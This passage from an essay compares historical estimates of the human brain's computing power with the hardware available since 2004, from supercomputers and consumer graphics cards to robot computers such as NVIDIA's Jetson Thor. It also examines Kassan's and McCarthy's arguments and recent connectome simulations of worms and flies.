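Even large disagreements about the level lead to only modest differences in dates if computers keep improving exponentially. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that each tenfold increase in the computing power required added about five years. They expected a $1 million machine to be able to run level 4 in 2019 if prices followed the trend for supercomputers, or in 2042 if they followed the slower trend for ordinary computers. For level 5 the dates were 2033 and 2068.

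Programmers could emulate a brain without understanding how it thinks if they had a complete map of its parts and the rules by which each part affects its neighbours. This would avoid the problem Kassan complained of, that nobody knew what to build, but the map and the rules are hard to get. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Simulating a network that small takes very little computing power, yet in 2020 no simulation behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations.

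In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought the most likely obstacles to whole brain emulation were raw computing power and the money for large scanning facilities. Computing power has since become less prominent in the discussion. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an essay that relies mainly on the *State of Brain Emulation 2025* report, divides the problem into two technical challenges, scanning a brain and "functionalization", or getting the scanned structure to work.

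### IBM's simulated cortex

While the roadmap was still a draft, an IBM team led by Dharmendra Modha was already running very large simulations on supercomputers. Its simulations reached the scale of a rat's cortex in 2007 and a cat's in 2009. The cat-scale model had more than a billion neurons and nearly ten trillion synapses, and it ran hundreds of times slower than real time.

The software saved work by updating a synapse only when a spike arrived, though it updated every neuron at each time step, for instance every thousandth of a second. Even so, according to Carlsmith, the team estimated in 2009 that simulating a human brain in real time would take more than 10^18 FLOP/s. That same year, a journalist quoted Modha as saying that a computer comparable to the brain would need 4 × 10^16 operations per second, at least 25 times fewer.

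The comparison with a cat angered Henry Markram, who led a rival project in Switzerland to simulate brain tissue in biological detail. He objected that IBM had reduced each neuron to a single point, without the branches and the many kinds of electrical channel that real cells have, and he thought the result was nowhere near a cat's brain. The model matched the cat in the number of parts, which guarantees little, as the worm shows. It could not do anything a cat does, such as see a mouse and chase it.

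Markram's own estimates depended just as heavily on the level of detail. He estimated that a very detailed simulation of the human brain would need 10^18 FLOP/s, and in 2018 he estimated that simulating its molecules would need about 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s.

### The energy limit

The brain runs on about 20 watts, which limits how much it can compute. In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989), the computer scientist Ralph Merkle used this limit to estimate the brain's computing power without guessing a firing rate. He argued that neither MIPS nor megaflops quite suited the brain and proposed counting synapse operations. He estimated how much energy a spike uses as it travels a given distance along a nerve fibre, and how many synapses it passes on the way. Dividing the brain's energy supply per second by the energy used per synapse gave about 2 × 10^15 operations per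 second, within a range of 10^13 to 10^16.

Physics also sets an absolute limit on how fast the brain can erase information. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit must release a minimum amount of heat that depends on temperature, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. The brain uses 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most 20 ÷ (3 × 10^-21), or about 7 × 10^21, bits per second.

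To turn this into a limit on FLOP/s, Carlsmith had to assume that one FLOP is enough to replace whatever the brain does each time it erases a bit. Physics doesn't guarantee this, because a computer can in theory do long calculations while erasing hardly any bits. But the brain shows no sign of working this way, since a single spike in the cortex releases more than ten billion times the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Several of the physicists and computer scientists Carlsmith consulted expected the true requirement to be far below the limit.

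The limit also helps to interpret the larger emulation figures. If each operation erased one bit, level 6 would take more than 1,000 times as many operations as the brain's energy supply allows, and level 10 more than 10^21 times as many. These figures must therefore measure the arithmetic needed to simulate the brain's chemistry, not how much the brain computes in any ordinary sense. Similarly, a glass of water isn't calculating anything, but following every molecule in it would take an enormous computer.

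### The estimates compared

The last column compares each estimate with the robot computer of 2004.

| Source | Basis | Brain, operations per second | Shortfall in 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler | Speech recognition | 10^12 | 10^3 |
| Drexler | Translation | 10^13 | 10^4 |
| Moravec | Retina | 10^14 | 10^5 |
| Kurzweil | Locating sounds | 10^14 | 10^5 |
| Kurzweil | Cerebellum | 10^15 | 10^6 |
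| Carlsmith | Classifying images | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 | 10^4 to 3 × 10^8 |
| Carlsmith | Synapse count | 10^13 to 10^17 | 10^4 to 10^8 |
| Kurzweil | Synapse count | 10^16 | 10^7 |
| Bostrom | Synapse count | 10^17 | 10^8 |
| AI Impacts | Communication | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | 10^7 to 3 × 10^8 |
| Merkle | Energy per signal | 2 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^6 |
| Modha | Comparable computer | 4 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^7 |
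| IBM team | Real-time simulation | more than 10^18 | more than 10^9 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Level 3, groups of neurons | 10^15 | 10^6 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Level 4, neurons that fire | 10^18 | 10^9 |
| Kurzweil | Copy of one person's mind | 10^19 | 10^10 |
| Carlsmith | Absolute energy limit | at most 7 × 10^21 | at most 7 × 10^12 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Level 5, electrical state | 10^22 | 10^13 |
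| Sandberg and Bostrom | Level 6, chemicals | 10^25 | 10^16 |
| Markram | Molecules | 4 × 10^29 | 4 × 10^20 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Level 10, single molecules | 10^43 | 10^34 |

Estimates of the shortfall range from a factor of a thousand to a factor of 10^34, a spread of 31 orders of magnitude. Without the emulations and the energy limit, they range from a thousand to a few hundred million, still a spread of more than five orders of magnitude.

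### Behaviour or biology?

Some of the spread comes from uncertainty about neurons, which better measurements could resolve. The number of synapses is uncertain by a factor of about ten. The assumed firing rates differ by a factor of 2,000, from one spike every ten seconds to Kurzweil's 200 a second, though the energy argument rules out most of that range.

How much a single neuron computes is harder to establish. In 2020 researchers trained an artificial network to imitate a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron, and the network needed seven layers to predict the neuron's spikes to the nearest thousandth of a second. Carlsmith estimated that running such a network needs about 10^10 FLOP/s, so running one for every neuron in the brain would need 10^21. He gave the result little weight, because a smaller network might do as well and the brain may not depend on such exact timing. In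 recordings from networks of thousands of neurons, about ten variables can describe most of the activity, which suggests that modelling each cell separately may be wasteful.

Some of the spread also comes from how programmers write the simulation, not from how brains work. Carlsmith's high synapse count and Sandberg and Bostrom's level 4 both assume 10^15 connections. Carlsmith counts computation for a synapse only when a spike arrives, at most once a second on average, while Sandberg and Bostrom update each synapse 1,000 times a second whether or not a spike has arrived. This adds three orders of magnitude to their estimate.

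But by far the largest differences come from what the machine is meant to reproduce. Kurzweil's estimate rises from 10^16 to 10^19 when the aim is to copy a particular person, because he then allows 1,000 calculations for each signal. Sandberg and Bostrom's figures for the same brain rise by 28 orders of magnitude between level 3 and level 10.

To test whether counting parts gives a good estimate of computing power, Carlsmith applied the method to a machine whose power is known. The V100, a graphics chip widely used for AI, has about 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks about a billion times a second. Someone who didn't know how it worked might allow one operation per transistor per tick and conclude that it performs 2 × 10^19 operations per second. It actually performs about 10^14, so the estimate is about 200,000 times too high. The error arises because thousands of transistors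 work together on each multiplication. A count of synapses could be too high for the same reason, or too low if the important computation happens inside the cells.

A robot has to reproduce human behaviour but doesn't need human brain chemistry, so the estimates based on functions and synapses are more relevant here than those based on emulating the brain. After reviewing all the methods, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain at any task, given the right software, and less than 10% likely that more than 10^21 would be needed. If 10^15 is right, the robot computer of 2004 was a million times too slow, a gap ten times larger than Moravec had estimated.

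A robot might need less computing power than the whole brain has, but probably not much less. The cerebellum contains about 80% of the brain's neurons, and a few people are born without one and have only mild intellectual problems. However, their movements are often clumsy, and a robot has to control its movements. The cerebellum also accounts for only about a tenth of the brain's mass and less than a tenth of its energy use, so leaving it out would save much less computing than its share of neurons suggests.

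## Was computing power the thing that was missing?

In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) wrote that "the computers of 30 years ago were fast enough" if only people knew how to program them. Those computers ran at about 1 MIPS, roughly a hundred-millionth of the 10^14 operations per second that Moravec estimated for the brain.

McCarthy held that whenever people outperform computers at a task, or computers need a lot of computation to match them, programmers do not understand the mental mechanisms that do the task efficiently. Chess programs, for example, had reached grandmaster level, but he said Deep Blue did many millions of times as much computation as it would have needed if, like a person, it had divided the position into parts and analysed them separately. Programs still played the board game Go very badly, which he blamed on the same missing mechanism.

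McCarthy's rule is flawed because no success achieved with fast hardware can count against it. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo used neural networks, a search through possible moves and a great deal of computing to beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go in 2016. Under the rule, that win showed only that AlphaGo's makers did not yet understand Go.

McCarthy had made a more testable claim in a lecture at Stanford in March 2004. He said human-level AI would not come from the next thousandfold increase in computer speed, from bigger neural networks, or from more facts of the same kind in Cyc, a project to type common knowledge into a computer (McCarthy, 2004). He thought it would probably need fundamental new ideas and might take five years or 500.

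Most of the ideas he was looking for concerned common sense. He wanted a program to absorb new facts without a person redesigning it, to work out what solid objects are like from flat images and touch, and to combine planning with reflex, as people do when they find their keys in a pocket and pull them out. He hoped to express much of this in formal logic, though he thought imitating biology should also work eventually.

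McCarthy thought AI was missing genius, and in 1978 he put the amount at 1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells, five Faradays and 0.3 Manhattan Projects, according to Guillén Torres in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*. He also suspected that the answer would look obvious afterwards. In the recorded talk *AI will be simple*, he said that the hardest part of a future textbook would be explaining why nobody had thought of it 200 years earlier.

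### Reasoning and sensing

Moravec accepted that the view could seem plausible for reasoning, but in *Ripples and Puddles* he called it "preposterous for sensing". Eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second. A 1 MIPS computer receiving one megabyte a second can spend only one instruction on each byte, barely enough to copy it. Even McCarthy had written, in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, that well-programmed computers of 1976 could reach human-level intelligence but only "perhaps" human-level vision.

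Moravec was surely right that 1 MIPS was too little for a robot that has to see while it moves. But he had also claimed that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known and only needed faster machines. McCarthy called this "simply false", and the evidence of 1976 favoured him, because nobody had a program for recognizing a cup or tying a shoelace that would have worked on a faster machine.

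Moravec expected such programs because evolution had already produced intelligence. He told Hanson in 1998 that natural selection had done so in no more than about 10^18 survival experiments, including all the failures, and that engineers had already retraced much of the route. He concluded that a feasible amount of trial and error should be enough. The argument shows that a search can find a solution, but 10^18 is a very large number of experiments.

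### How Kassan reached 600 billion

Kassan agreed with McCarthy that nobody knew what to program, and went on to argue that nobody ever would, because the task was too big. Kassan did not show his working, but his inputs reproduce each of his totals:

| Kassan's result | Calculation that gives it |
|---|---|
| The cortex has 100 million times as many neurons as a worm | 30 billion ÷ 300 |
| It is 600 billion times as complicated as any artificial neural network | 10^15 synapses × 10,000 numbers each ÷ 17 million connections |
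| A program for it would be 25 million times as long as Windows | 10^15 lines ÷ 40 million lines |
| The program would contain 20 trillion errors | 10^15 lines ÷ 125 lines per function point × 2.5 errors |

A function point is a unit for the amount of work a program does, and Kassan took it to be about 125 lines of code.

Kassan's figure of 17 million connections is a mistake. He imagined a network with three layers of 64 units. Each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, and the units in the last layer also connect to one another. That makes 64 × 64 + 64 × 64 = 8,192 connections between layers and 64 × 63 ÷ 2 = 2,016 pairs within the last layer. The total is 10,208, or about 12,000 if each pair needs a connection in both directions. Kassan's figure matches 64 × 64 × 64 × 64, or 16.8 million, so he seems to have multiplied where he should have added.

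The error weakened his case, because with 10,208 connections the cortex comes out about 10^15 times as complicated as the network, more than 1,600 times his published ratio.

He also extended his claim from a typical network to "any artificial neural network yet devised", although larger ones had existed for years. LeNet-5, which Yann LeCun and colleagues described in 1998, read handwritten digits from a grid of 1,024 pixels, whereas Kassan thought 64 inputs was the usual limit. It had about 340,000 connections, but many shared the same strength, so training had to set only 60,000 numbers. Because of the multiplication error, Kassan's "at least 600 billion" still holds as a lower bound for LeNet-5, since both figures are far below 17 million.

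Kassan's ratio also depends heavily on his figure of 10,000 numbers per synapse. One neuroscientist he asked suggested that describing a synapse would take megabytes, and another estimated that 5,000 to 20,000 large molecules take part in its working. Moravec had allowed one byte. The ratio falls from 600 billion to 60 million if a synapse needs only one number, as a connection in an artificial network does, and rises to 60 trillion if it needs a million. Kassan added that a simulation might have to process all these numbers a thousand times a second, or 10^22 a second for the cortex. That matches Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for simulating the electrical state of small pieces of each cell, so he was estimating the computing needed to copy a brain's biology, not to match its behaviour.

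### Does someone have to write every connection?

Kassan's argument depends mostly on comparing the brain's synapses to the code in Windows. He counted each synapse as one line of code and then applied the failure rates of large software projects. By the statistics he cited, about two out of three projects with 12.5 million lines fail, so a project 25 million times the size of Windows would have essentially no chance of success.

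Kassan anticipated this objection. He conceded that the program might be fairly simple, with all the complexity in the data for each neuron and synapse, but dismissed the distinction between program and data as "unimportant". The distinction is decisive. Large software projects fail because people have to write the lines of code, understand how they interact and find the mistakes, and nobody does this for the connections of a neural network.

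Learning sets them instead. The usual procedure starts with random strengths and repeats four steps:

1. Give the network an example, such as a photograph of a cup.
2. Measure how far its output is from the right answer.
3. Calculate, for each connection, whether making it slightly stronger would increase or reduce the error.
4. Change every connection a little in the direction that reduces the error.

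A network with one connection shows the arithmetic. Its output is the input multiplied by a strength w. Suppose the input is 2 and the right answer is 6. If w starts at 1, the output is 2, which is 4 too low. The squared error is (2w − 6)², and its slope at w = 1 is 4 × (2 − 6) = −16. The minus sign means that raising w will reduce the error. Subtracting 0.05 times the slope from w raises it to 1.8 and the output to 3.6, which reduces the shortfall from 4 to 2.4. Each further step cuts the shortfall by another 40%. After ten steps it is about 0.02, and w is very close to 3, a value the program was never given.

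In a large network the third step uses backpropagation, which became widely known in 1986. It works backwards from the output and finds the slope for every connection in one pass, so the same short program can train ten connections or ten billion. The programmer Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT defines a language model in about 300 lines of code and can load the 1.5 billion connection strengths of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. NanoGPT relies on much longer software libraries, but those do not grow with the network. By Kassan's rule, GPT-2 would be a program almost 40 times as long as Windows, with 30 million errors.

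The rule already had a counterexample in 2009, when IBM ran its model on the scale of a cat's cortex. By that rule, the simulation's nearly ten trillion synapses made it equivalent to 250,000 copies of Windows, with 200 billion errors, yet it ran. Errors in connection strengths are also much less harmful than errors in code. Slightly changing every line of Windows would destroy it, but engineers routinely round the connection strengths of a finished network to a few digits to save memory, and the network usually works almost as well as before.

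The networks have grown much larger since then. The leading AI companies rarely publish the sizes of their best models, but in July 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, which anyone can download and which has about a trillion connection strengths, 100 million times as many as Kassan's three-layer example. Kassan counted 10,000 numbers for each synapse, and by that measure the human cortex is still ten million times as complicated as Kimi K2. If one synapse counts the same as one connection, it is a thousand times as complicated.

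Kassan's test of language illustrates the same point. In the sentence "The committee denied the group a parade permit because they advocated violence", the word "they" means the group. If "feared" replaces "advocated", it means the committee. Kassan argued that no program could tell which without a store of knowledge about committees and marches, and he had good reason to think such a store was out of reach. Cyc's founder, Douglas Lenat, had predicted in the 1980s that Cyc would have human-level breadth and depth of knowledge by 2001, and it did not. But by 2019, language models trained on large amounts of text were answering about nine in ten questions of this kind correctly. They did need the knowledge, as Kassan said, but they learned it from the text instead of having people enter it by hand.

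### Can anyone test what a network has learned?

Kassan also objected that nobody could test such software. A grid of 8 by 8 black or white squares has 2^64 possible patterns, or about 18 billion billion. A human retina has 127 million light-sensitive cells, and even if each could only be on or off, the number of possible images would have more than 38 million digits.

Kassan's arithmetic is right, but no software meets his standard. He wrote that testers of a word processor check its behaviour for every possible input, but there are more than 100 trillion ways to type just ten letters, so testers check a sample. If a network misreads 100 of 10,000 new images, its true error rate on images like those is very probably between 0.8% and 1.2%, however many images are possible.

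Kassan's point partly holds, because a sample gives little assurance about situations that differ from it, and a robot in an unfamiliar house will meet many. He was also right that nobody can repair a trained network by finding the faulty line. Developers usually train it further, and then have to check that they have not made it worse at something else.

### Three million cockroaches

Kassan had a stronger argument when he said that size alone does not produce intelligence. He estimated that an insect's brain has 10,000 neurons and the human cortex has 30 billion. Three million cockroaches would therefore have as many neurons as a human cortex, but he thought that grafting their brains together would not make them any cleverer.

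His neuron count for an insect was too low. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) gives about 140,000 neurons for the brain of an adult fruit fly, a tiny insect, and Moravec had associated a million neurons with the behaviour of a bee as early as 1976. By these counts, about 210,000 flies or 30,000 bees would match the human cortex, and the argument works just as well with either.

The brains of whales and elephants, which are larger than ours, are also evidence for this, as are the largest brain simulations. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* (2025) describes trials on large clusters of graphics chips that approached the scale of the human brain, though with much simplified neurons. These simulations didn't produce a mind, and there was no reason to expect them to, because neurons have to be connected in the right way and with the right strengths.

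This part of the argument is aimed at people who expected intelligence to emerge once a computer was big enough. It is weaker against Moravec, who always assumed that someone would have to write or evolve the right program.

### A map is not a model

The best evidence that hardware was not the only obstacle came from the worm *C. elegans*. When Kassan wrote, biologists had known the wiring diagram of its nervous system for 20 years but had not turned it into a working model.

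Progress since then has been slow. According to Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains*, the engineer Giovanni Idili resolved on Twitter on January 1, 2010 to simulate the worm's whole brain. The exchange that followed led to OpenWorm, a volunteer project that started in early 2011. Fifteen years later, OpenWorm's *Frequently Asked Questions* reported a simulation of crawling, with 302 neurons, 95 muscles and a body made of about 100,000 simulated particles. By the project's standard, the crawl's speed, wavelength and frequency should be within 15% of measurements from real worms. Sensory responses and egg-laying were still on the to-do list. Other groups have modelled particular behaviours, but none has a model that does everything a worm does.

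The worm's wiring diagram shows which neurons connect and how many synapses they share, but not how strongly or quickly one affects another. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* proposes measuring these effects by activating the neurons one at a time, or in sets, and recording how all the others respond. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* concludes that a lack of experimental data, more than hardware or algorithms, is the main barrier to better models.

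In 2026 the Janelia research campus and Google released a map of a male fruit fly's entire central nervous system, which has more than 166,000 neurons, according to *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* in Tom's Hardware. The map includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so a simulated brain can now be connected to a simulated body. Within weeks of the release, hobbyists had virtual flies playing video games.

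Even a simple simulation can reproduce some of the activity in a fly's brain. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, describes a 2024 model by Philip Shiu and colleagues that gave every neuron the same properties. It set each connection's strength by multiplying the number of synapses by a single constant, positive for neurons that excite and negative for those that inhibit. When the researchers switched on the neurons that taste sugar, activity spread to those that extend the fly's mouthparts, as it does in a real fly. A fly's wiring is largely inborn, which probably helps. Mammals rely much more on learning, and a map that leaves out the strength of their synapses would miss more of what they learn.

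Computing power is no obstacle at the scale of a fly. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), a hobbyist's account of a simulation of all 166,700 neurons, reports that a consumer graphics card takes about 14 milliseconds to simulate 20 milliseconds of the fly's activity. But Mineault found that most of the game-playing demonstrations whose code he could find did not cover the whole path from sensation to movement. The simulated fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had been trained on one song, could not play others and made little use of what it saw. Other projects added a flexible trained network, which accounted for most of the performance.

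Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, showed how misleading this can be. They connected a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly's body with six legs, randomly wiring 148 sensors in the body to the worm's sensory neurons. A separate artificial network then learned, by trial and error, to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements like those of real flies. The virtual fly walked convincingly, but the result is not evidence of how either animal works. Worms have no legs, and a fly has more motor neurons for its leg muscles alone than the worm has neurons in total. Brunton and colleagues think a randomly wired network would have worked just as well in place of the worm's, because only the added network learned.

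*The digital sphinx* appeared two weeks after Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly's brain, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Reviewers for the journal eLife welcomed the paper as a counterweight to such sensationalism but complained that it ignored many earlier models of the worm.

Kassan's distinction between mapping and modelling has held up for 20 years. But the sphinx also shows that a trained network can make a body walk without a faithful model of any animal's brain, so modelling the worm that Kassan took as a warning is not a necessary step towards a robot that walks.

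### Marble and cathedrals

"The programs aren't ready to go," Kassan wrote, "because there aren't any programs." He thought Moravec's supporters drew the wrong lesson from chess, where victory had taken a lot of programming and chess knowledge as well as computing power. Software had also improved more slowly than hardware. He estimated that personal computers had become about 100,000 times as powerful in 25 years, but word processors had not improved by that much.

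Eight years later the roboticist Alan Winfield, of the University of the West of England, made a more careful version of this case in *Why robots will not be smarter than humans by 2029* (Robohub, 2014). He was answering Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to overtake people by 2029. Winfield agreed that robots would need a great deal of computing power, but compared having it to having the marble for a cathedral without a design or the knowledge of how to build one.

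Winfield thought that whole new theories of intelligence and of how it develops were missing. He argued that a robot's body and mind have to be designed together, and that engineers had no method for doing that. An adult's intelligence also takes years of growth and teaching, so even a robot with the right potential might not mature by 2029. Kassan had made a similar point about Cog, a robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose builders hoped it would one day behave like a two-year-old. A real two-year-old grows up because it already has a human brain, but a robot that imitates one might never develop past that stage.

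The comparison with marble fails for the same reason as Kassan's comparison with Windows, because learning turns computing power and examples into a working program, while marble can't turn into a design. Winfield named the ability to learn something and apply it to completely different problems as an unsolved part of intelligence. Language models have since made a lot of progress towards this in writing and programming, without any accepted theory of intelligence. Winfield's points about bodies have aged better, since a robot can't practise in the world faster than its motors allow.

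The turning point came in 2012 with a network called AlexNet. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained it at the University of Toronto to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and it made far fewer mistakes than any rival. Its basic design resembled LeNet-5's, and it learned by backpropagation. It used some new techniques, but the biggest change was scale. AlexNet had 60 million connection strengths, and training it on 1.2 million labelled photographs took five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games.

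The training took roughly 5 × 10^17 operations. A 1 MIPS computer of the 1970s would have needed about 16,000 years. The home computer of 2008, which Moravec rated at 10,000 MIPS, would have needed about 19 months running constantly at full speed. A program written by people who understood vision might need far less computation, as McCarthy might have argued, but nobody has written one. The computers he considered fast enough were too slow for anyone to discover that training worked.

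Neither side in the mid-2000s had estimated how many labelled photographs would be needed. People spent several years labelling them one by one, and without them the programs running on graphics cards would have had nothing to learn from.

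## Has computer hardware closed the gap?

Computers of three very different sizes have passed Moravec's estimate for the brain, 100 trillion (10^14) operations per second. The largest supercomputer passed it in 2005, a graphics card costing about $1,000 in 2018, and a computer made for robots in 2022. These dates rely on peak or benchmark speeds, and under a stricter count the dates for the graphics card and the robot computer would be years later.

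### The largest supercomputers

On March 24, 2005, the US government announced in *NNSA/LLNL supercomputer breaks computing record* (2005) that BlueGene/L, an IBM supercomputer at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, had reached 135.3 trillion operations per second. TOP500's *June 2005* ranked it the fastest computer in the world at 136.8 trillion, with the second machine at 91 trillion. By November IBM had doubled its size. eWeek's *IBM Dominates Semiannual Top 500 Supercomputer List* gave its new speed as 280.6 trillion and called that nearly three times as fast as the average human brain, which is true only if Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed is roughly right.

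When Kassan published his essay in 2006, one computer in the world already exceeded Moravec's estimate. But even that computer's smaller June 2005 version drew 716 kilowatts, about as much power as 36,000 human brains use.

The fastest machine is now LineShine in Shenzhen, China. It kept first place in the TOP500 ranking in November 2026 with 2.198 × 10^18 operations per second, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). That is 22,000 times Moravec's figure. The record speed has doubled about every 18 months since June 2005.

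### A $1,000 machine

Moravec's forecast was about a much cheaper computer. In his note of April 2004, Moravec expected a $1,000 machine to reach 100 trillion operations per second by about 2030. He also recalled his earlier forecasts, which assumed smaller figures for the brain and larger budgets:

| Forecast made | Operations per second | Machine | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
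| 1974 | 10^12 | A project like Apollo, costing a few billion dollars | About 1984 | Nobody funded it |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer, given a weapons laboratory's effort | Late 1990s | A weapons laboratory had one by 1997 |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 | Three $600 graphics cards had this peak speed in 2009 |
| Late 1990s | 10^14 | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 | 2018 to about 2030, depending on the count |

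The forecast of the late 1970s was accurate about hardware. About 20 years later, the supercomputer ASCI Red at Sandia National Laboratories passed a trillion operations per second. However, it was used to simulate nuclear weapons, and Moravec noted that the supercomputers of the early 2000s were not available for robotics either.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts checked the price trend about halfway through the last forecast. According to Grace (2015), the line Moravec drew in 1997 implied that $1,000 should by then buy about 2.3 million MIPS, or roughly a trillion FLOP/s. Grace estimated the actual price at $3 per billion FLOP/s, so $1,000 bought about a third of the predicted amount. This is a small error for an 18-year-old forecast of a quantity that grows exponentially.

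Graphics cards then sped up progress. In September 2018 NVIDIA released the RTX 2080 Ti, which started at $999 and could do about 108 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. In 2020 the RTX 3080 did 119 trillion for $699, leaving about $300 of a $1,000 budget for the rest of the computer. By this measure, Moravec's forecast was about ten years too cautious.

Moravec's date looks about right for operations on 32-bit numbers, which are closer to what the computers of 2004 handled. The RTX 5090, released in January 2025, does about 105 trillion of these operations per second, but its list price was $1,999, so $1,000 bought only half of what his figure requires. In 2017, $1,000 bought about a sixth. If the price of computing keeps falling at that rate, $1,000 will buy the full amount in about 2029 or 2030. Adjusting for inflation makes the date earlier, since $1,999 in 2025 was worth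 about $1,200 in 2004 dollars.

### A computer that a robot can carry

Tesla began fitting its cars in 2019 with a computer that could do 144 trillion operations per second, but a car has more room and power than most robots. In 2022 NVIDIA released the Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots with a peak of 275 trillion operations per second, as TechPowerUp reported. A smaller version, the Orin NX, uses about as much power as the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. According to NVIDIA, the Orin NX reaches up to 100 trillion operations per second on 10 to 25 watts.

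The successor, Jetson Thor, went on sale on August 25, 2025. NVIDIA (2025) gave its peak speed as 2,070 trillion operations per second, its power limit as 130 watts and the price of a developer kit as $3,499. Early users included Boston Dynamics, Figure and Agility Robotics, all of which make humanoid robots. Thor's peak is about 20 times Moravec's figure and two million times the speed of the computer in Seegrid's 2004 cart.

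In July 2026 NVIDIA raised the price of the Thor kit to $5,499 and that of the Orin NX from $599 to $999, according to Notebookcheck's *Nvidia quietly increases Jetson prices by up to 101%*. NVIDIA gave no reason, but observers blamed the cost of memory chips. Moravec had assumed in his forecast that computing would keep getting cheaper. At launch, $1,000 spent on Thor bought about 148 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. It now buys 94 trillion, slightly less than his figure.

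### What counts as an operation?

One of Moravec's instructions is a step such as adding two ten-digit numbers, but Thor's headline speed counts operations on 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 values. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers in 4-bit pieces takes 64 small multiplications, just as long multiplication of two eight-digit numbers takes 64 single-digit ones.

NVIDIA's headline figure for Thor also counts operations that the chip skips. When half of a network's connection strengths are zero, in a suitable pattern, Thor can skip the operations that use them.

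Maheshwari (2025), in *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI*, lists Thor's processors and its speeds for several kinds of number. They give very different results:

| What counts | Thor, trillions per second | Compared with Moravec's figure |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit operations, including skipped ones | 2,070 | 21 times faster |
| 4-bit operations | 1,035 | 10 times faster |
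| 8-bit operations | 517 | 5 times faster |
| 16-bit operations | about 259 | 2.6 times faster |
| 32-bit operations on the graphics cores | about 8 | 12 times slower |
| Instructions on the ordinary processor | about 0.15 | 700 times slower |

The last two rows are calculated. Thor has 2,560 graphics cores, each of which can do a multiplication and an addition 1.57 billion times a second, for a total of about 8 trillion operations a second. Its ordinary processor has 14 cores running at 2.6 billion cycles a second. If each core completes four instructions per cycle, the processor completes about 150 billion instructions a second.

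The ordinary processor is therefore only about 150 times as fast as the computer in Seegrid's cart. Most of the progress since 2004 has come from doing thousands of simple operations at once, which helps only if the work can be divided. Moravec's mapping program divided badly on the Connection Machine in 1992, but neural networks divide very well because most of their multiplications don't depend on one another.

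For vision, an 8-bit operation is probably the fairest match for a 2004 instruction. Cameras commonly record brightness in eight bits, and neural networks usually tolerate rounding. A conventional vision program also spends many of its instructions on fetching data and keeping count, so a 2004 instruction did not always do more useful work than an 8-bit multiplication.

The next table shows when hardware crossed 10^14 under both counts. The strict count includes only operations on numbers of 32 bits or more, while the generous one also includes peak speeds for numbers with fewer bits. The supercomputer date is the same under both because the TOP500 ranking uses Linpack, a test with 64-bit numbers.

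| Machine | Generous count | Strict count |
|---|---|---|
| Largest supercomputer | March 2005 | March 2005 |
| $1,000 machine | 2018 | About 2030 |
| Computer carried by a robot | 2022 | 2025 for a robot that can supply 575 watts; otherwise not yet |

The 575 watts is the power draw of an RTX 5090 graphics card. A large wheeled robot could carry one, but the card would soon drain a humanoid's battery.

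### Memory and sustained speed

Even the strict count uses peak speeds, which computers rarely reach because their processors have to wait for data. The Linpack test involves solving a large, dense set of equations, which lets processors reuse data they have already fetched. Another test, HPCG, needs fresh data from memory at nearly every step. TOP500 reports that LineShine managed 22 × 10^15 operations per second on HPCG, 1% of its Linpack speed. If earlier machines lost as much, the crossing for supercomputers would move from 2005 to 2011, when Japan's K computer passed 10^16 operations per second on Linpack.

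Robot computers have the same problem. Thor can read 273 billion bytes a second from memory, which is 546 billion connection strengths at 4 bits each. If it uses each strength for only one multiplication and one addition, it does 1.1 trillion operations per second, about a ninetieth of Moravec's figure. Programmers can raise this rate by using each strength for many inputs at once, such as every patch of an image.

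In Maheshwari's measurements, Thor produced about 12.6 tokens (pieces of words) per second with Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion connection strengths, while handling up to eight requests at once. Each token takes about two operations per connection strength, so the output required about 1.8 trillion operations per second. Including the reading of the requests might raise this to 30 trillion, still less than a third of Moravec's figure.

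Thor's peak computing speed is 7.5 times that of the AGX Orin, but it ran NVIDIA's robot model GR00T N1.5 only 2.7 times as fast. It ran a smaller Llama model only 1.34 times as fast, almost exactly the ratio between the two computers' memory speeds. In July 2026 NVIDIA announced the T3000, due in early 2027, with the same memory speed as Thor but only 42% of its peak computing speed. NVIDIA expects the T3000 to run robot models about as fast as Thor, which suggests that much of Thor's computing power goes unused.

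Memory size has also grown more slowly than speed. Thor's 128 gigabytes are about an 800th of the 100 million megabytes that Moravec guessed for the brain.

### The computing power needed for training

All these comparisons concern running compute. Like the mid-2000s estimates, they leave out training compute, the operations spent on teaching a model beforehand.

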